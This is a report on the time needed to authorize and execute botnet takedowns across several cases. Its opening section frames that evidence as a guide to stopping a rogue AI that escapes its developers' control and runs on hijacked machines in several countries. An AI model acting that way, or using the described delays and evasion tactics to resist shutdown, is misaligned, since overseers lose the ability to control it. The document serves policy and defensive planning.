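# How long it takes to authorize botnet takedowns, and what that implies for stopping a rogue AI

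## What a botnet takedown is and who must approve it

A botnet is a network of infected devices that an operator controls remotely without the owners' consent. The devices may be home computers, office servers or internet routers, and operators use them to steal passwords, send spam, install ransomware or flood websites with traffic. A takedown cuts the operators off from the devices. Police forces, prosecutors and technology companies have carried out takedowns since about 2009. Many of these takedowns needed a judge's permission and so produced dated complaints, affidavits and warrants.

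That trail is also relevant to the newer problem of stopping a rogue AI, which is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and deployer and that they cannot simply switch off. To stop one running on rented or hijacked computers in several countries, a government would have to find the machines, obtain legal authority over them, and persuade or compel the companies that host them. Botnet investigators have done all of this many times, and the dates from their cases are some of the best available evidence on how long it takes.

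### How a botnet works and how to break one

A device joins a botnet when malicious software (malware) infects it, often because someone opened a malicious attachment or an attacker exploited an unpatched flaw. The device then contacts a command-and-control server, a computer that sends instructions to infected devices. Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords from Windows computers for nearly a decade, worked this way. According to an April 2011 description by the Department of Justice, infected computers routinely requested commands from the servers, and the operators used the same channel to deliver new versions of the malware to stay ahead of antivirus software. If no server answered, the malware kept recording keystrokes.

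Infected devices usually find the server through a domain name. An operator who loses one server can then rent another and point the same name at it. Two kinds of company stand behind every name: the registry keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com, and a registrar sells those names to customers. (Peer-to-peer botnets, whose infected devices pass instructions to one another, have no single server to find and call for other methods.)

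Defenders can disrupt this arrangement in three ways. They can seize the servers, which stops the operators from controlling the botnet until they point their domains at a replacement. They can have the domains redirected to a sinkhole, a server run by defenders, so that infected devices report there instead. This leaves the malware in place but shows the defenders which devices have it. Or they can use the botnet's own channel to send the infected devices a command or file that stops or deletes the malware. This last method does the most good but is legally the most delicate, because it changes victims' computers, usually without their knowledge.

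### Who has to agree

| Method | Who carries it out | Whose agreement a US operation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Seize servers | Police, with the hosting company | Prosecutors and a judge; foreign authorities for servers abroad |
| Redirect domains | The registry or registrar | Prosecutors and a judge; a registry abroad must volunteer or receive an order from its own courts |
| Send a command or file | Investigators, through a substitute server or the malware itself | Prosecutors and a judge, or the owners' consent; foreign authorities for devices abroad |

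A hosting company or registry cannot refuse a valid order and must do the work it requires, but a US order does not bind a company with no presence in the United States. Where the companies are located therefore matters. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Preliminary Injunction* (2011) against Coreflood lists 15 of the botnet's domains with the companies behind each. The registrars were in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Singapore, but all three registries were in Virginia, so an American judge could reach every domain on the list without involving another government.

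Seizing servers and arresting suspects is harder when they are abroad. The formal channel is a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, in which one country asks another to gather evidence or seize property on its behalf. Gavin Wilde and Emma Landi interviewed dozens of officials and practitioners for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their paper, *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime* (2024), reports that arrest and extradition usually involve delays of months or years, even where such a treaty exists.

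Some takedowns do not go through prosecutors. Companies such as Microsoft have filed their own lawsuits against botnet operators, and military commands have acted against botnets under orders that no judge reviews.

### The American legal routes

Domain seizure treats a domain name as property used to commit a crime. The main federal hacking statute makes such property subject to forfeiture (18 U.S.C. 1030(i)), and a drug statute lets a judge order its seizure before anyone has been convicted or even caught (21 U.S.C. 853(f)). The judge must find probable cause to believe that a conviction would make the property forfeitable, and that a restraining order might not be enough to preserve it. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) describes probable cause as a fair probability, which can fall short of more likely than not. The warrant can be short. The U.S. District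 Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Warrant of Seizure and Sealing Order*, from May 2018, is two pages plus an attachment. It gives agents 14 days to serve the registry Verisign, in person or by fax or email, and orders Verisign to lock one domain and point it at two new name servers, the machines that tell other computers where a domain leads.

The civil restraining order comes from a lawsuit instead of a criminal case. Two statutes, 18 U.S.C. 1345 and 2521, let federal prosecutors sue to stop certain frauds and the illegal interception of communications, and they allow a court to take whatever action will prevent a continuing and substantial injury to the victims. Prosecutors normally start by seeking an ex parte temporary restraining order, which a court grants without first hearing the other side. They must show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the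 other side could respond. The order expires after 14 days unless the court extends it, and the court can replace it with a preliminary injunction, which the defendants have a chance to oppose. This route is flexible because one order can both bind registries and authorize a substitute server. However, a botnet that involved neither fraud nor wiretapping would fall outside both statutes. The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill in the 2021–2022 Congress that would have extended section 1345 to damage on 100 or more computers.

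The remote-search warrant is the newest of the three. Under the old Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a magistrate judge could, with few exceptions, issue warrants only for property inside the judge's own district. The United States has 94 federal districts, and a large botnet has victims in most of them. In 2013 the Department of Justice asked the judiciary's rules committee to change the rule, arguing that nobody could coordinate 94 simultaneous warrants in practice. In its public case for the change, *Ensuring Botnets Are Not "Too Big to Investigate"*, the department stressed that agents would still have to meet the same constitutional requirements, but in front of only one court. The Supreme Court sent the amendment to Congress on 28 April 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures*. It took effect on 1 December 2016, after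 what Coppage's *The New Rule 41* describes as a three-year review.

The part that concerns botnets is Rule 41(b)(6)(B). It allows a magistrate judge in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred to authorize remote access to computers inside or outside that district, on three conditions:

- the investigation concerns a violation of 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5), which forbids damaging computers without authorization;
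- the computers to be searched are themselves "protected computers" (in effect, anything connected to the internet) that someone has damaged in this way;
- those computers are in five or more districts.

None of this is hard to show for an ordinary botnet. The statute defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, and unwanted malware qualifies. In an application to clean hacked Microsoft Exchange mail servers, attached to the Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), an FBI agent used public registration records and the approximate location of internet addresses to establish the number of districts. Rule 41 covers searching, seizing and copying, but it does not mention repair. Prosecutors therefore treat the malware as evidence and as an instrument of the crime, so that removing it counts as a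 seizure. Wilde and Landi note that some legal scholars doubt whether such operations would survive a challenge without a statute behind them, since Rule 41 is a rule of procedure and not an act of Congress.

Agents normally have 14 days to execute a Rule 41 warrant, and they must do it in daytime unless the judge finds good cause for other hours. Judges have often allowed botnet searches at any hour. They can also let agents delay notifying the computers' owners, generally by up to 30 days.

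The judge and the agent need not meet. Rule 4.1 of the same rules lets the agent send the affidavit electronically and swear to it by telephone, and lets the judge sign the warrant and send it back electronically. The FBI used this procedure against Qakbot, a botnet that spread ransomware. The applicant attested by telephone to the warrant application filed in Los Angeles on 23 August (Department of Justice, 2023). Distance and office hours therefore need not add much to the time a warrant takes, though writing the affidavit still takes time.

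### Four measures of time

"How long did the takedown take?" has no single answer, because the work falls into stages that different people control.

- **Preparation time** runs from the first investigation of a target to the request for legal permission.
- **Approval time** runs from that request to the decision. Each body that must agree has its own, since a judge who signs within the hour does nothing to hurry a foreign ministry.
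- **Execution time** runs from permission to the moment the operators lose control.
- **Recovery time** runs from the takedown to the return of the botnet or its operators.

Court papers are good evidence of when a takedown was approved and carried out, but much weaker evidence of how long it took to prepare. Preparation also includes the internal sign-offs at the FBI and the Department of Justice that come before any filing.

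### Coreflood, April 2011

Coreflood was the first US case in which a court let the government send stop commands to infected computers, though Krebs on Security (2011), a news site on computer crime, noted a Dutch precedent in the Bredolab botnet. Coreflood's five command-and-control servers were in Arizona, Georgia, Texas, Ohio and California, according to Schwartz (2011), in *FBI Busts Coreflood Botnet*, and ordinary search warrants could cover them. But seizing the servers would have left the malware running on hundreds of thousands of computers across the country, and in 2011, before Rule 41 was amended, no single warrant could cover all of those computers. That is probably one reason the government filed a civil suit.

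Prosecutors in Connecticut filed the suit against 13 unidentified "John Doe" defendants on Monday 11 April 2011, according to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2017), a filing in a later case that cites Coreflood as a model. Some press accounts differ by a day. The court granted the restraining order on 12 April. The same day, according to the Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), agents seized the five servers and many domains and switched on two substitute servers, which answered every request from an infected computer in the United States with an instruction for the malware to stop running. The court took about a day to approve the takedown, and agents carried it out in less than a day.

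Such speed was possible only because everything else was ready. The substitute server started work on the day a judge permitted it, so somebody must have built and tested it beforehand. The Department of Justice credited Microsoft and the Internet Systems Consortium, a nonprofit that maintains core internet software, with help. We don't know how long the preparation took, because the department described the investigation by the FBI's New Haven office only as "ongoing" and gave no starting date. A summary on the security news site HITB says that the botnet stole 190 gigabytes of data between March 2009 and February 2010. If that figure came from the investigators' own evidence, the evidence reached back more than a year before the suit, but we don't know when they obtained it. According to Krebs on Security, Coreflood already included some 378,000 computers by 2008, about three years before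 the one-day approval.

The restraining order lasted only 14 days, so the government requested an injunction on Saturday 23 April. Judge Vanessa Bryant granted it on Monday 25 April, a day before the order expired. No defendant had appeared to object. The injunction also addressed whether sending a command to a victim's computer is a search or seizure that needs a warrant. Bryant held that protecting the public was a special need beyond ordinary law enforcement, that this need made the usual warrant requirement impracticable, and that the intrusion was minimal and reasonable. The government could send stop commands only to computers reasonably believed to be in the United States, and could keep nothing from them except the internet address, network port and time of contact. Owners could opt out. By 2017 prosecutors were less willing to rely on the special-need argument alone, and in the memorandum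 that cites Coreflood they also asked for a search warrant, "in an abundance of caution".

Foreign approval also appears to have been quick. In *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* (2011), an FBI agent told the court that Estonian authorities, responding to a treaty request, had reported the seizure of several related servers later in the week of 12 April. Neumiller did not say when the request was sent, so approval could have taken much longer than those few days. The Estonian servers were believed to be predecessors of the American ones, and the operation did not have to wait for them.

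eWeek's *FBI Claims Victory in Neutralizing Coreflood, But Needs Time for Total Fix* reported that daily requests from infected US computers fell from about 800,000 on 13 April to under 100,000 on 22 April. Requests are an imperfect count of infections, because a computer sends more of them each time it restarts. The government estimated that the botnet shrank by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% overseas, where computers received no stop commands. Much of the decline must therefore have had other causes. The most likely is that antivirus software could easily recognize the malware once it stopped receiving updates. Meanwhile, the stop commands gave victims time to clean up the infections. One hospital network found about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers infected, and could repair them without also having to stop an ongoing loss of data.

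The commands worked because Coreflood was an old botnet that didn't check who sent them. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) pointed out that many newer botnets authenticate their commands, so infected devices ignore instructions from anyone but the operators.

Permanent removal went more slowly because the government chose to ask the owners first. By mid-June the FBI had written consent from 24 organizations and had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to their computers, as Krebs on Security (2011) reported from a court filing. The FBI then asked to shut down the remaining substitute server because monitoring it closely was tying up agents. It acknowledged that Coreflood would start running again on any computer still infected. But the government kept the domains, so the operators could not reach those computers or collect what the malware stole.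 In August 2011 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Connecticut declared the botnet no longer a threat (*U.S. Attorney's Report to the District*, 2011). The botnet's recovery time was therefore at least four months, with no sign of a return.

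## Blocking the domains of Conficker and Avalanche

Prosecutors could take Coreflood's domains because the botnet relied on a list short enough to attach to a court order. Other operators removed that weakness with a domain-generation algorithm, which is code in the malware that computes new domain names from the date. On any given day, every infected device computes the same list and tries the names on it. The operator runs the code too, registers one of the names shortly before the devices are due to try it, and waits for them to make contact.

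In ICANN's *CPH DNS Abuse Comm Update* (2026), the transcript of a session at the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, Gabriel Andrews of the FBI described how botnet operators came to generate domain names by algorithm. Early malware contained a fixed numerical address, and police seized the address. Operators then switched to a domain name, and police seized the name. The FBI could still do this in 2018 with the router botnet VPNFilter, which used a single domain. An algorithm can generate thousands of names that nobody has registered yet. Police have to keep the operator from using any of them for as long as infected devices remain, because one missed name can be enough to restore control.

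The algorithm fixes the list of domains in advance, so defenders who extract the algorithm from a copy of the malware can work out which names the botnet will use next month or next year. Registries can then block those names from being registered, or register them and point them at a sinkhole. The defenders need help from every registry whose domain ending appears on the list, and getting all of them to agree can take much longer than extracting the algorithm.

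### Conficker's first 250 names a day

Conficker was a worm, malware that spreads between computers without anyone opening a file. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on 23 October 2008. The main account of the response is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security and based on interviews with 15 of the people involved. The review dates the first variant to 21 November 2008. That variant computed 250 domain names a day, ending in .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz. A second variant followed on 29 December and added .cn, .ws and .cc. Estimates of the number of infected computers varied widely, but nearly all exceeded five million.

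Conficker accepted only code that carried its author's cryptographic signature, so defenders who took control of one of its domains could not send the infected computers a stop command like the one the FBI later sent to Coreflood. They could only keep the author from reaching those computers.

Researchers broke the algorithm easily, and by mid-January 2009, according to ICANN, they were working out which names the worm would use next. Paying to register them was harder. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a security firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day at its own expense. In late 2008, another firm, FireEye, had registered the future names of the spam botnet Srizbi but could not afford to continue, and the operators regained control after about two weeks.

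On 28 January Support Intelligence asked ICANN for financial relief. Under ICANN's contracts with the registries that run generic endings such as .com, a registry could register names to itself only through an accredited registrar, and it owed ICANN a fee for each name. ICANN's *Expedited Registry Security Request Process Posted* (2009) records that ICANN approved the registrations verbally and waived all the fees. ICANN said it had never received such a request before.

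The registries agreed quickly, partly through luck. Only three companies ran the five original domain endings, and all three were at a conference in Atlanta on 3 February, along with ICANN's management and lawyers, the FBI, Microsoft and several of the researchers. The registries volunteered to block the names. The group had expected more difficulty with China's .cn, but the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday ended. When the Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every name the worm would generate over the next ten days.

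Approval thus took about two weeks from the request to ICANN and rested on voluntary agreement, not a court order. But the announcement came 83 days after the worm first appeared, and by then the worm had infected millions of computers.

### From 250 names to 50,000

Conficker's author responded within weeks. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) dates the discovery of a new variant to 4 March (Microsoft calls it Conficker.D, most other researchers Conficker C). From 1 April, the variant would generate 50,000 names a day, or about 18 million a year, under 110 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. Each infected computer would try only 500 of the day's names, so the author could use a single missed name to reach roughly 1% of the computers running the new variant. The defenders still had to block all 50,000 each day, because nobody could predict which name the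 author would pick.

They had four weeks. SRI International, a research institute, published a first analysis of the code by 8 March, and ICANN spent the rest of the month contacting registries. ICANN had never tried to coordinate all the country registries in an emergency. Some of its contact details were wrong, or led to people with no authority to act. Some registries first had to check their national regulations, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Others would not block domains without a court order. Piscitello points out that when the list of domains changes every day, waiting even a day for an order hampers the response.

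According to Microsoft, ICANN had the cooperation of all 110 top-level domains (the technical term for endings) by 1 April. The Rendon Group says that "the vast majority" of the country registries cooperated and that a few thought the request would break domestic rules, but it also reports that the Conficker Working Group blocked all of that day's names. Perhaps cooperation in a few countries stopped short of blocking. This was still a fast response from organizations in some 100 countries that had no obligation to the working group.

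The infected computers did nothing unusual on 1 April. ICANN had told the public beforehand not to expect a sudden wave of disruption. A week later, Conficker's author got around the domain block by using the new variant's ability to pass updates directly from one infected computer to another. The update was a further version that installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. Some members of the group had already suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy meant to use up their time. By mid-2010, when the review was written, Conficker's author had made no further move and nobody had publicly identified them.

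### What the volunteers did and where they failed

The work behind the block was mostly unpaid. Researchers at SRI and the Honeynet Project reverse-engineered the malware. Georgia Tech stored the data from the sinkholes. Other members computed each day's list of domains, sent it to the registries and checked it again just before the domains became active, often at night or on weekends.

They also had to check every name that already had an owner. The worm's list for 13 March included a domain belonging to Southwest Airlines. Millions of infected computers might have overwhelmed the site, but the airline redirected the domain to a sinkhole in time. Some other owners turned out to be criminals, and the registrars shut down their sites. The group also mistakenly took down a few legitimate sites, which it restored promptly after the owners complained. Checking matters because careless seizures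 can cut off many innocent users, as happened when Microsoft seized domains from the company No-IP in 2014. The group did this checking without any regulator overseeing its decisions.

Even so, two names were left unblocked, on 10 and 17 March. The Rendon Group attributes these lapses largely to human error, such as mistakes in generating the list. Every computer infected with the older variants tried all 250 names, so a single unblocked name could let the operators reach a large part of the botnet. Nearly a million computers moved to the new variant, some of them before the first of these mistakes.

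The group's members thought their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers. They had kept the author away from most of the botnet, but a year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still carried the first two variants. There was therefore no obvious point at which to stop blocking domains. The group discussed when to stop as early as February 2009 but never decided. Nearly all the country registries agreed to continue only until the end of that year, and some then withdrew, citing the cost and doubts about their legal position.

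The group's informality caused other problems. By late March about 300 people were on the mailing list, too many to make decisions, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. The group relied on people who already knew one another, so it overlooked some who could have helped; one researcher who joined late said nobody had invited his team. The US government as an institution contributed little. According to Piscitello, nobody kept a formal log, which made it hard to work out afterwards who had done what.

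### ICANN's waiver process

In October 2009 ICANN turned its verbal approvals into a written procedure, the Expedited Registry Security Request. Only registries for generic endings could use it, and only for incidents that needed immediate action. In August 2021 ICANN opened the procedure to registrars as well and renamed it the Security Response Waiver, as it announced in a letter to them (ICANN (2021)). ICANN's *Security Response Waiver (SRW) Requests for Registrars* sets out the current steps for a registrar:

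1. The registrar emails a form that describes the incident, names the contract terms it wants ICANN to waive, and states whether it has already acted or needs an answer first. The incident can be malicious activity that threatens the domain name system, a threat to registrations at the registrar itself, or a court order that requires action against a specific security threat.
2. ICANN reviews the form. It may ask for more information, and it may contact the police or a researcher to confirm that the incident is real.
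3. ICANN replies in writing within 15 calendar days of receiving everything it needs. It can grant a waiver, update an old one, decide that an old one already covers the case, or refuse and give its reasons.

Waiting fifteen days for a reply would be far too slow against a list that changes daily, but a registrar can ask for a faster one, for which ICANN sets no fixed time. In an emergency, the registrar can act first and apply for a retroactive waiver. The 2009 version also covered steps a registry had already taken. Fessenden (2022) told registries in a letter that they too could now mark a request as urgent.

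A waiver only lifts a contract term for as long as the incident requires. It does not order anyone to block a name, and a registry that prefers to do nothing never has to apply for one. A waiver is not always necessary, either. A commentator at internetnews.me remarked in August 2021 that a court order would override an ICANN contract anyway. Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Improving the Workflow of Fighting Botnets* (2022) explains that a registry can reserve the names without a court order or a waiver. That stops the botnet from using them but gives investigators no list of infected devices. To get one, they need a sinkhole, so the registry has to register the names, which incurs ICANN's fees and often involves a judge.

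ICANN seems to approve these requests readily. Fessenden wrote that registries had often used the process while working with police against botnets, some of which had infected hundreds of thousands of devices. At the ICANN session in March 2026, John Crain, who had worked on the Conficker response for ICANN, said he did not think ICANN had ever turned a request down. ICANN's *Security Response Waiver Request Metrics* lists yearly counts of requests, the endings and domains they cover, how many came before or after the action, and their outcomes. It does not include response times, so the 15-day limit is a poor guide to how long a waiver takes in practice.

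Coordination is the harder problem, because in principle each registry files its own request, even when a botnet uses a hundred domain endings. *Registries unveil plan to tackle botnet abuse with mass takedowns* (Murphy, 2021) describes a framework meant to help registries register botnet domain names in advance without paying fees. The framework guides registries and police through their options, but following it is voluntary. At the 2026 session, 17 years after Conficker, the registries were still only proposing a more efficient way to issue waivers to many companies at once, and a coordinator, possibly ICANN, to connect them with investigators.

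### Avalanche, November 2016

Avalanche was a network of compromised computers that its operators rented to other criminals, who used it to control their own malware. At least 17 malware families depended on it, according to Symantec's *Avalanche malware network hit law enforcement takedown*. German prosecutors in Verden and police in Lüneburg led the investigation. It lasted more than four years, according to INTERPOL's *‘Avalanche’ network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016).

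The action was very short by comparison. On 30 November 2016, authorities in 30 countries arrested five people, searched 37 premises and seized 39 servers. Hosting companies took another 221 servers offline after receiving abuse notices, without a seizure. The operation also seized, blocked or sinkholed more than 800,000 domains. *Avalanche* (2016), by the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that took part, describes three days of work at Europol's headquarters, ending with the public announcement on 1 December. CircleID's *‘Avalanche’ Network Dismantled in an International Cyber Operation* (2016) also credits ICANN, the registries and the Registrar of Last Resort, a nonprofit that takes over malicious domains.

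Unlike the Conficker volunteers, the investigators obtained court orders. Andrews said at the ICANN session that some registries had wanted a court order for every action. US prosecutors therefore computed the hundreds of thousands of domain names that the malware would generate over the following year and asked a court for permission to seize them all. They had to repeat the process a year later. The orders covered registries within reach of an American court, while ICANN waivers covered fees and contract terms. Registries abroad still had to volunteer or be reached through their own countries' legal systems.

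This arrangement largely solves the problem of daily lists. A judge can take a week to approve a year of domain names in advance without leaving any of them available to the operators, provided that the first order is in place before the takedown begins. Andrews thought that renewing orders every year for every such botnet would eventually overload the courts, and preferred voluntary action by the registries. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network describes another solution, "evergreen" orders, which let the parties add new names for the life of the botnet without starting a new case.

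Planning so far ahead creates difficulties. Operators who learn that someone has cracked their algorithm can change it, so investigators must keep their plans from the public while sharing them with dozens of registries. Some of the names will also already be registered. Under 1% of Avalanche's 800,000 names were, but that could still mean checking several thousand one by one. Each name is dangerous for only a short period, but Crain said that most registries had no system for temporary blocks and in effect blocked the whole list forever. Some registries now block hundreds of thousands of names, many of which probably no longer need to be blocked.

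### Italy's 30-minute rule

Blocking can be fast when the law requires it and nobody has to review the request, as in Italy. Under a 2023 law against illegal football streams, copyright holders enter domain names and IP addresses into the Piracy Shield platform, which the communications regulator AGCOM oversees. Internet providers must block each entry within 30 minutes, without a judge seeing it first. Supporters of the deadline argue that a match would be over before a court could rule.

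The network researcher Raffaele Sommese described the results in ICANN's *SSAC Lightning Talks (1 of 2)* (2026). In February 2024 someone entered an address belonging to Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many other sites, and tens of thousands of websites became unreachable from Italy. On 19 October an entry blocked a domain that Google Drive uses to deliver files. The block lasted from 18:56 until 00:20, but users had trouble for about a day because computers temporarily store the answers to domain lookups.

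AGCOM does not publish the list of blocks, so Sommese and his colleagues worked from a leaked copy and confirmed its entries one at a time on AGCOM's lookup page. Between February 2024 and June 2025 they counted about 10,000 blocked addresses and 42,000 blocked domain names. They then found about 7,000 other domain names at the blocked addresses, of which about 2,000 were still reachable. They inspected these by hand and found that at least 510 had nothing to do with streaming. A Portuguese hosting company lost its Italian connections for 325 domains and noticed only because its Italian customers stopped responding to invoices.

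At first there was no formal way to challenge a block. An amendment later gave owners five days to object, which does little for those who don't know they are on the list. In June 2025, 98% of the blocks on numerical addresses were still in place, though some of the addresses had passed to new, legitimate users. More than half of the domain names had been released by then, but Sommese attributed this mainly to the platform's limit of 20,000 names. Once the list was full, the platform removed older entries whether or not they still led to illegal streams. The streamers moved to new addresses.

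The deadline is only partly to blame. Many unrelated websites can share one numerical address, so blocking an address does more collateral damage than blocking a domain name, however long the review. The rule also applies to internet providers, who can filter only their own customers' traffic, whereas a registry can disable a name worldwide. But the Google Drive block was of a domain name, and even a brief check would probably have caught the mistake. The Conficker volunteers had time for such checks because they knew the names days or months ahead. When nobody can predict the next address, as with a pirate stream, a 30-minute limit leaves almost no time to find out who else is using it.

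## Microsoft's civil suits

When Microsoft sues a botnet's operators in an American court, a judge reviews the request but at first hears only Microsoft's side. Copyright holders in Italy, by contrast, can have an address blocked before anyone reviews the request. Microsoft has filed around 40 cases since 2008, according to its *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026). The company publishes many of the court papers, so its suits are good evidence of how long a judge takes when the applicant is not a government.

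### From complaint to injunction

Prosecutors can sue on the public's behalf, but a company has to show that the operators wronged the company itself, so Microsoft usually combines several claims. The claims in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction* (2020), which concerned a phishing scheme, include violations of the federal hacking statute and the federal trademark statute (the Lanham Act), and trespass to chattels, a common-law claim for interfering with someone else's property. The hacking statute lets a victim sue if the intrusion caused enough loss, normally at least $5,000 within a year. The trademark statute applies because criminals put Microsoft's names and logos on fake emails and sign-in pages. The trademark claim also helps to establish urgency, since courts often accept that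 money cannot repair a damaged reputation. Recent suits add claims under the racketeering statute, RICO, which lets Microsoft pursue everyone in a criminal enterprise in one case.

The operators are usually anonymous, so the complaint names "John Does", but the court still needs some connection to them. Google brought a similar suit in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025). The judge found a connection because the defendants distributed malware in New York and infected devices there.

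The table below shows the sequence in a June 2026 suit over Amadey, which gives attackers access to a computer, and StealC, which steals passwords from it. Most of the dates come from the list of filings in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026); the week of the cut-off comes from Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report*. The last column gives the general legal tests.

| Date | Step | What the company must show |
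|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Microsoft files a sealed complaint against five John Does in Miami | A legal wrong to the company, a link to the district, and a reason for secrecy |
| 11 June | The judge grants an ex parte restraining order | Sworn, specific facts showing immediate and irreparable injury before the defendants could respond, and a reason for not warning them |
| 15–19 June | Microsoft, police and other companies cut off servers and domains | Nothing further |
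| 24 June | Microsoft publishes the case and serves the defendants online | That electronic notice is reasonably likely to reach them |
| 7 July | The judge grants a preliminary injunction | Likely success, irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favor an injunction |
| 21 days after service, if nobody answers | Microsoft can seek a default judgment | Proper service, and alleged facts that would amount to a valid claim |

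In one day, the judge granted the restraining order and allowed Microsoft to serve the defendants electronically and to demand records from other companies early.

The registries and hosting companies that carry out such an order are not defendants, so Google cited the All Writs Act (28 U.S.C. 1651) in asking the court to order their help. The act lets federal courts issue further orders needed to make their decisions effective. Compliance can take longer than approval. In the phishing case, Microsoft filed on 30 June 2020 and the judge signed the order on 1 July, but domestic registries then had five business days to act, according to Law360's *Microsoft Sues To Block 'COVID-19 Themed' Phishing Scheme*.

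The rules for the later steps are demanding, but defendants hardly ever appear to contest them, so the judge usually sees only the plaintiff's evidence throughout the case. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, the case against the spam botnet Necurs, the court accepted email and a public website as proper notice, recorded that nobody had responded, and granted a permanent injunction.

An injunction covers a list of domains, and operators can register new ones the next day. Microsoft has therefore asked some courts to appoint a monitor who can approve adding domains to the list without a new motion. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists several such monitorships, mostly in cases against state-backed hackers. The monitorship for the Russian group Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft first sued in 2016, lasted until March 2025.

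### Waledac, February 2010

Microsoft first used this route against Waledac, a spam botnet of hundreds of thousands of computers. Microsoft's *Cracking Down on Botnets* (2010) reports that Waledac made about 651 million attempts to deliver spam to Hotmail, the company's email service, in 19 days of December 2009.

Microsoft spent months investigating the Waledac botnet and planning its legal strategy, according to CRN's *Microsoft Takes Down 277 Waledac Botnet Domains*. It then sued 27 John Does in Alexandria, Virginia. On 22 February 2010, a judge there ordered Verisign, the registry for .com and .net, to disconnect 277 domains. News reports from that week give the date of the order but not of the complaint, which Microsoft probably filed the same day or shortly before. Microsoft announced the operation on 24 February. A Microsoft lawyer said in AFP's *Microsoft uses law to cripple hacker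 spam network* (2010) that three days of work had cut the connections to the vast majority of infected computers.

Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) credits the secrecy of the order with letting the company take the domains before the operators could react. Infected computers also passed instructions to one another. An order to Verisign could not stop that traffic, and security researchers outside Microsoft helped disrupt it. The takedown did not remove the malware from infected computers, but by September Microsoft had seen no new infections and no communication within the botnet. Waledac therefore took more than six months to recover, if it recovered at all.

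### No-IP, June and July 2014

Microsoft's tenth takedown of this kind cut off far more legitimate users than criminals. No-IP, based in Reno, Nevada, provides dynamic domain names, which keep pointing to a customer's computer when its IP address changes. People use them to reach home servers and security cameras, but also to control malware. Microsoft was pursuing two malware families, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, which it had detected more than 7.4 million times in a year. It calculated that the operators of this malware got 93% of their domains from No-IP, according to eWeek's *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*.

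Microsoft says it asked a federal court in Nevada for an ex parte order on 19 June 2014 and received it on 26 June. The order gave the company authority over 23 of No-IP's domains. Those domains included almost 5 million customer names (hostnames), most of which had nothing to do with malware. Microsoft meant to send only the malicious traffic to its sinkhole. A similar filter had worked in 2012 on the Chinese service 3322.org, where criminals were using more than 70,000 subdomains, although its operator eventually cooperated.

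When Microsoft took over the domains on Monday 30 June, legitimate traffic stopped too. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* reports that nearly 5 million hostnames and 1.8 million customer websites and devices were affected. Krebs on Security (2014) also reported that millions of sites had gone down. Microsoft could not restore the service and gave the domains back after two days, according to a No-IP press release (2014). Some customers waited longer for repairs. No-IP acknowledged that it had been unable to restore service fully and immediately to most affected customers, in a statement quoted in Techdirt's *After Microsoft Returns All Of No-IP's Seized Domains And Settles Lawsuit* (2014).

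The companies settled around 9 July. In their joint announcement, No-IP's *Vitalwerks and Microsoft Reach Settlement*, Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks, which owns No-IP, had not knowingly helped the criminals.

Microsoft apologized for the outage, which it blamed on a technical error, but defended the suit. It argued that security researchers had repeatedly reported abuse of No-IP's domains and that No-IP had not done enough about it. No-IP replied that Microsoft had never reported the problem to its abuse department and had "secretly" sued instead, leaving No-IP no chance to object.

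No-IP has the stronger argument. Courts keep these orders secret so that the operators cannot move their servers. That is a good reason not to warn anonymous criminals, but a weak reason not to hear from a known company in the court's own state. No-IP could have told the judge how many customers shared the domains, and could have disabled the malicious hostnames one by one. According to the joint announcement, Vitalwerks took "immediate corrective action" once it saw the evidence. The seizure came 11 days after Microsoft's secret request, so asking No-IP first might well have been faster. No-IP might have responded slowly, or its customers might have noticed, but a sealed order requiring it to disable a list of hostnames would have removed most of that risk.

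The ordinary safeguards would not have helped No-IP's customers much. A plaintiff who gets a restraining order normally has to post security, but that money compensates parties to the case who were wrongly restrained, and the 1.8 million customers were not parties.

### Lumma, May 2025

Lumma was malware that subscribers rented to steal passwords, bank details and cryptocurrency. Microsoft counted more than 394,000 infected Windows computers between 16 March and 16 May 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* dates the suit to Tuesday 13 May. Microsoft filed it in Atlanta, citing the number of victims in the region. The court issued a sealed order the same week, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How a global malware operation was taken down from a federal court* (2025), so approval took a few days at most. The order let Microsoft seize, suspend or block about 2,300 domains.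 The defendants were ten unidentified people, including the main developer, whom Microsoft knew only as "Shamel" and believed to be in Russia.

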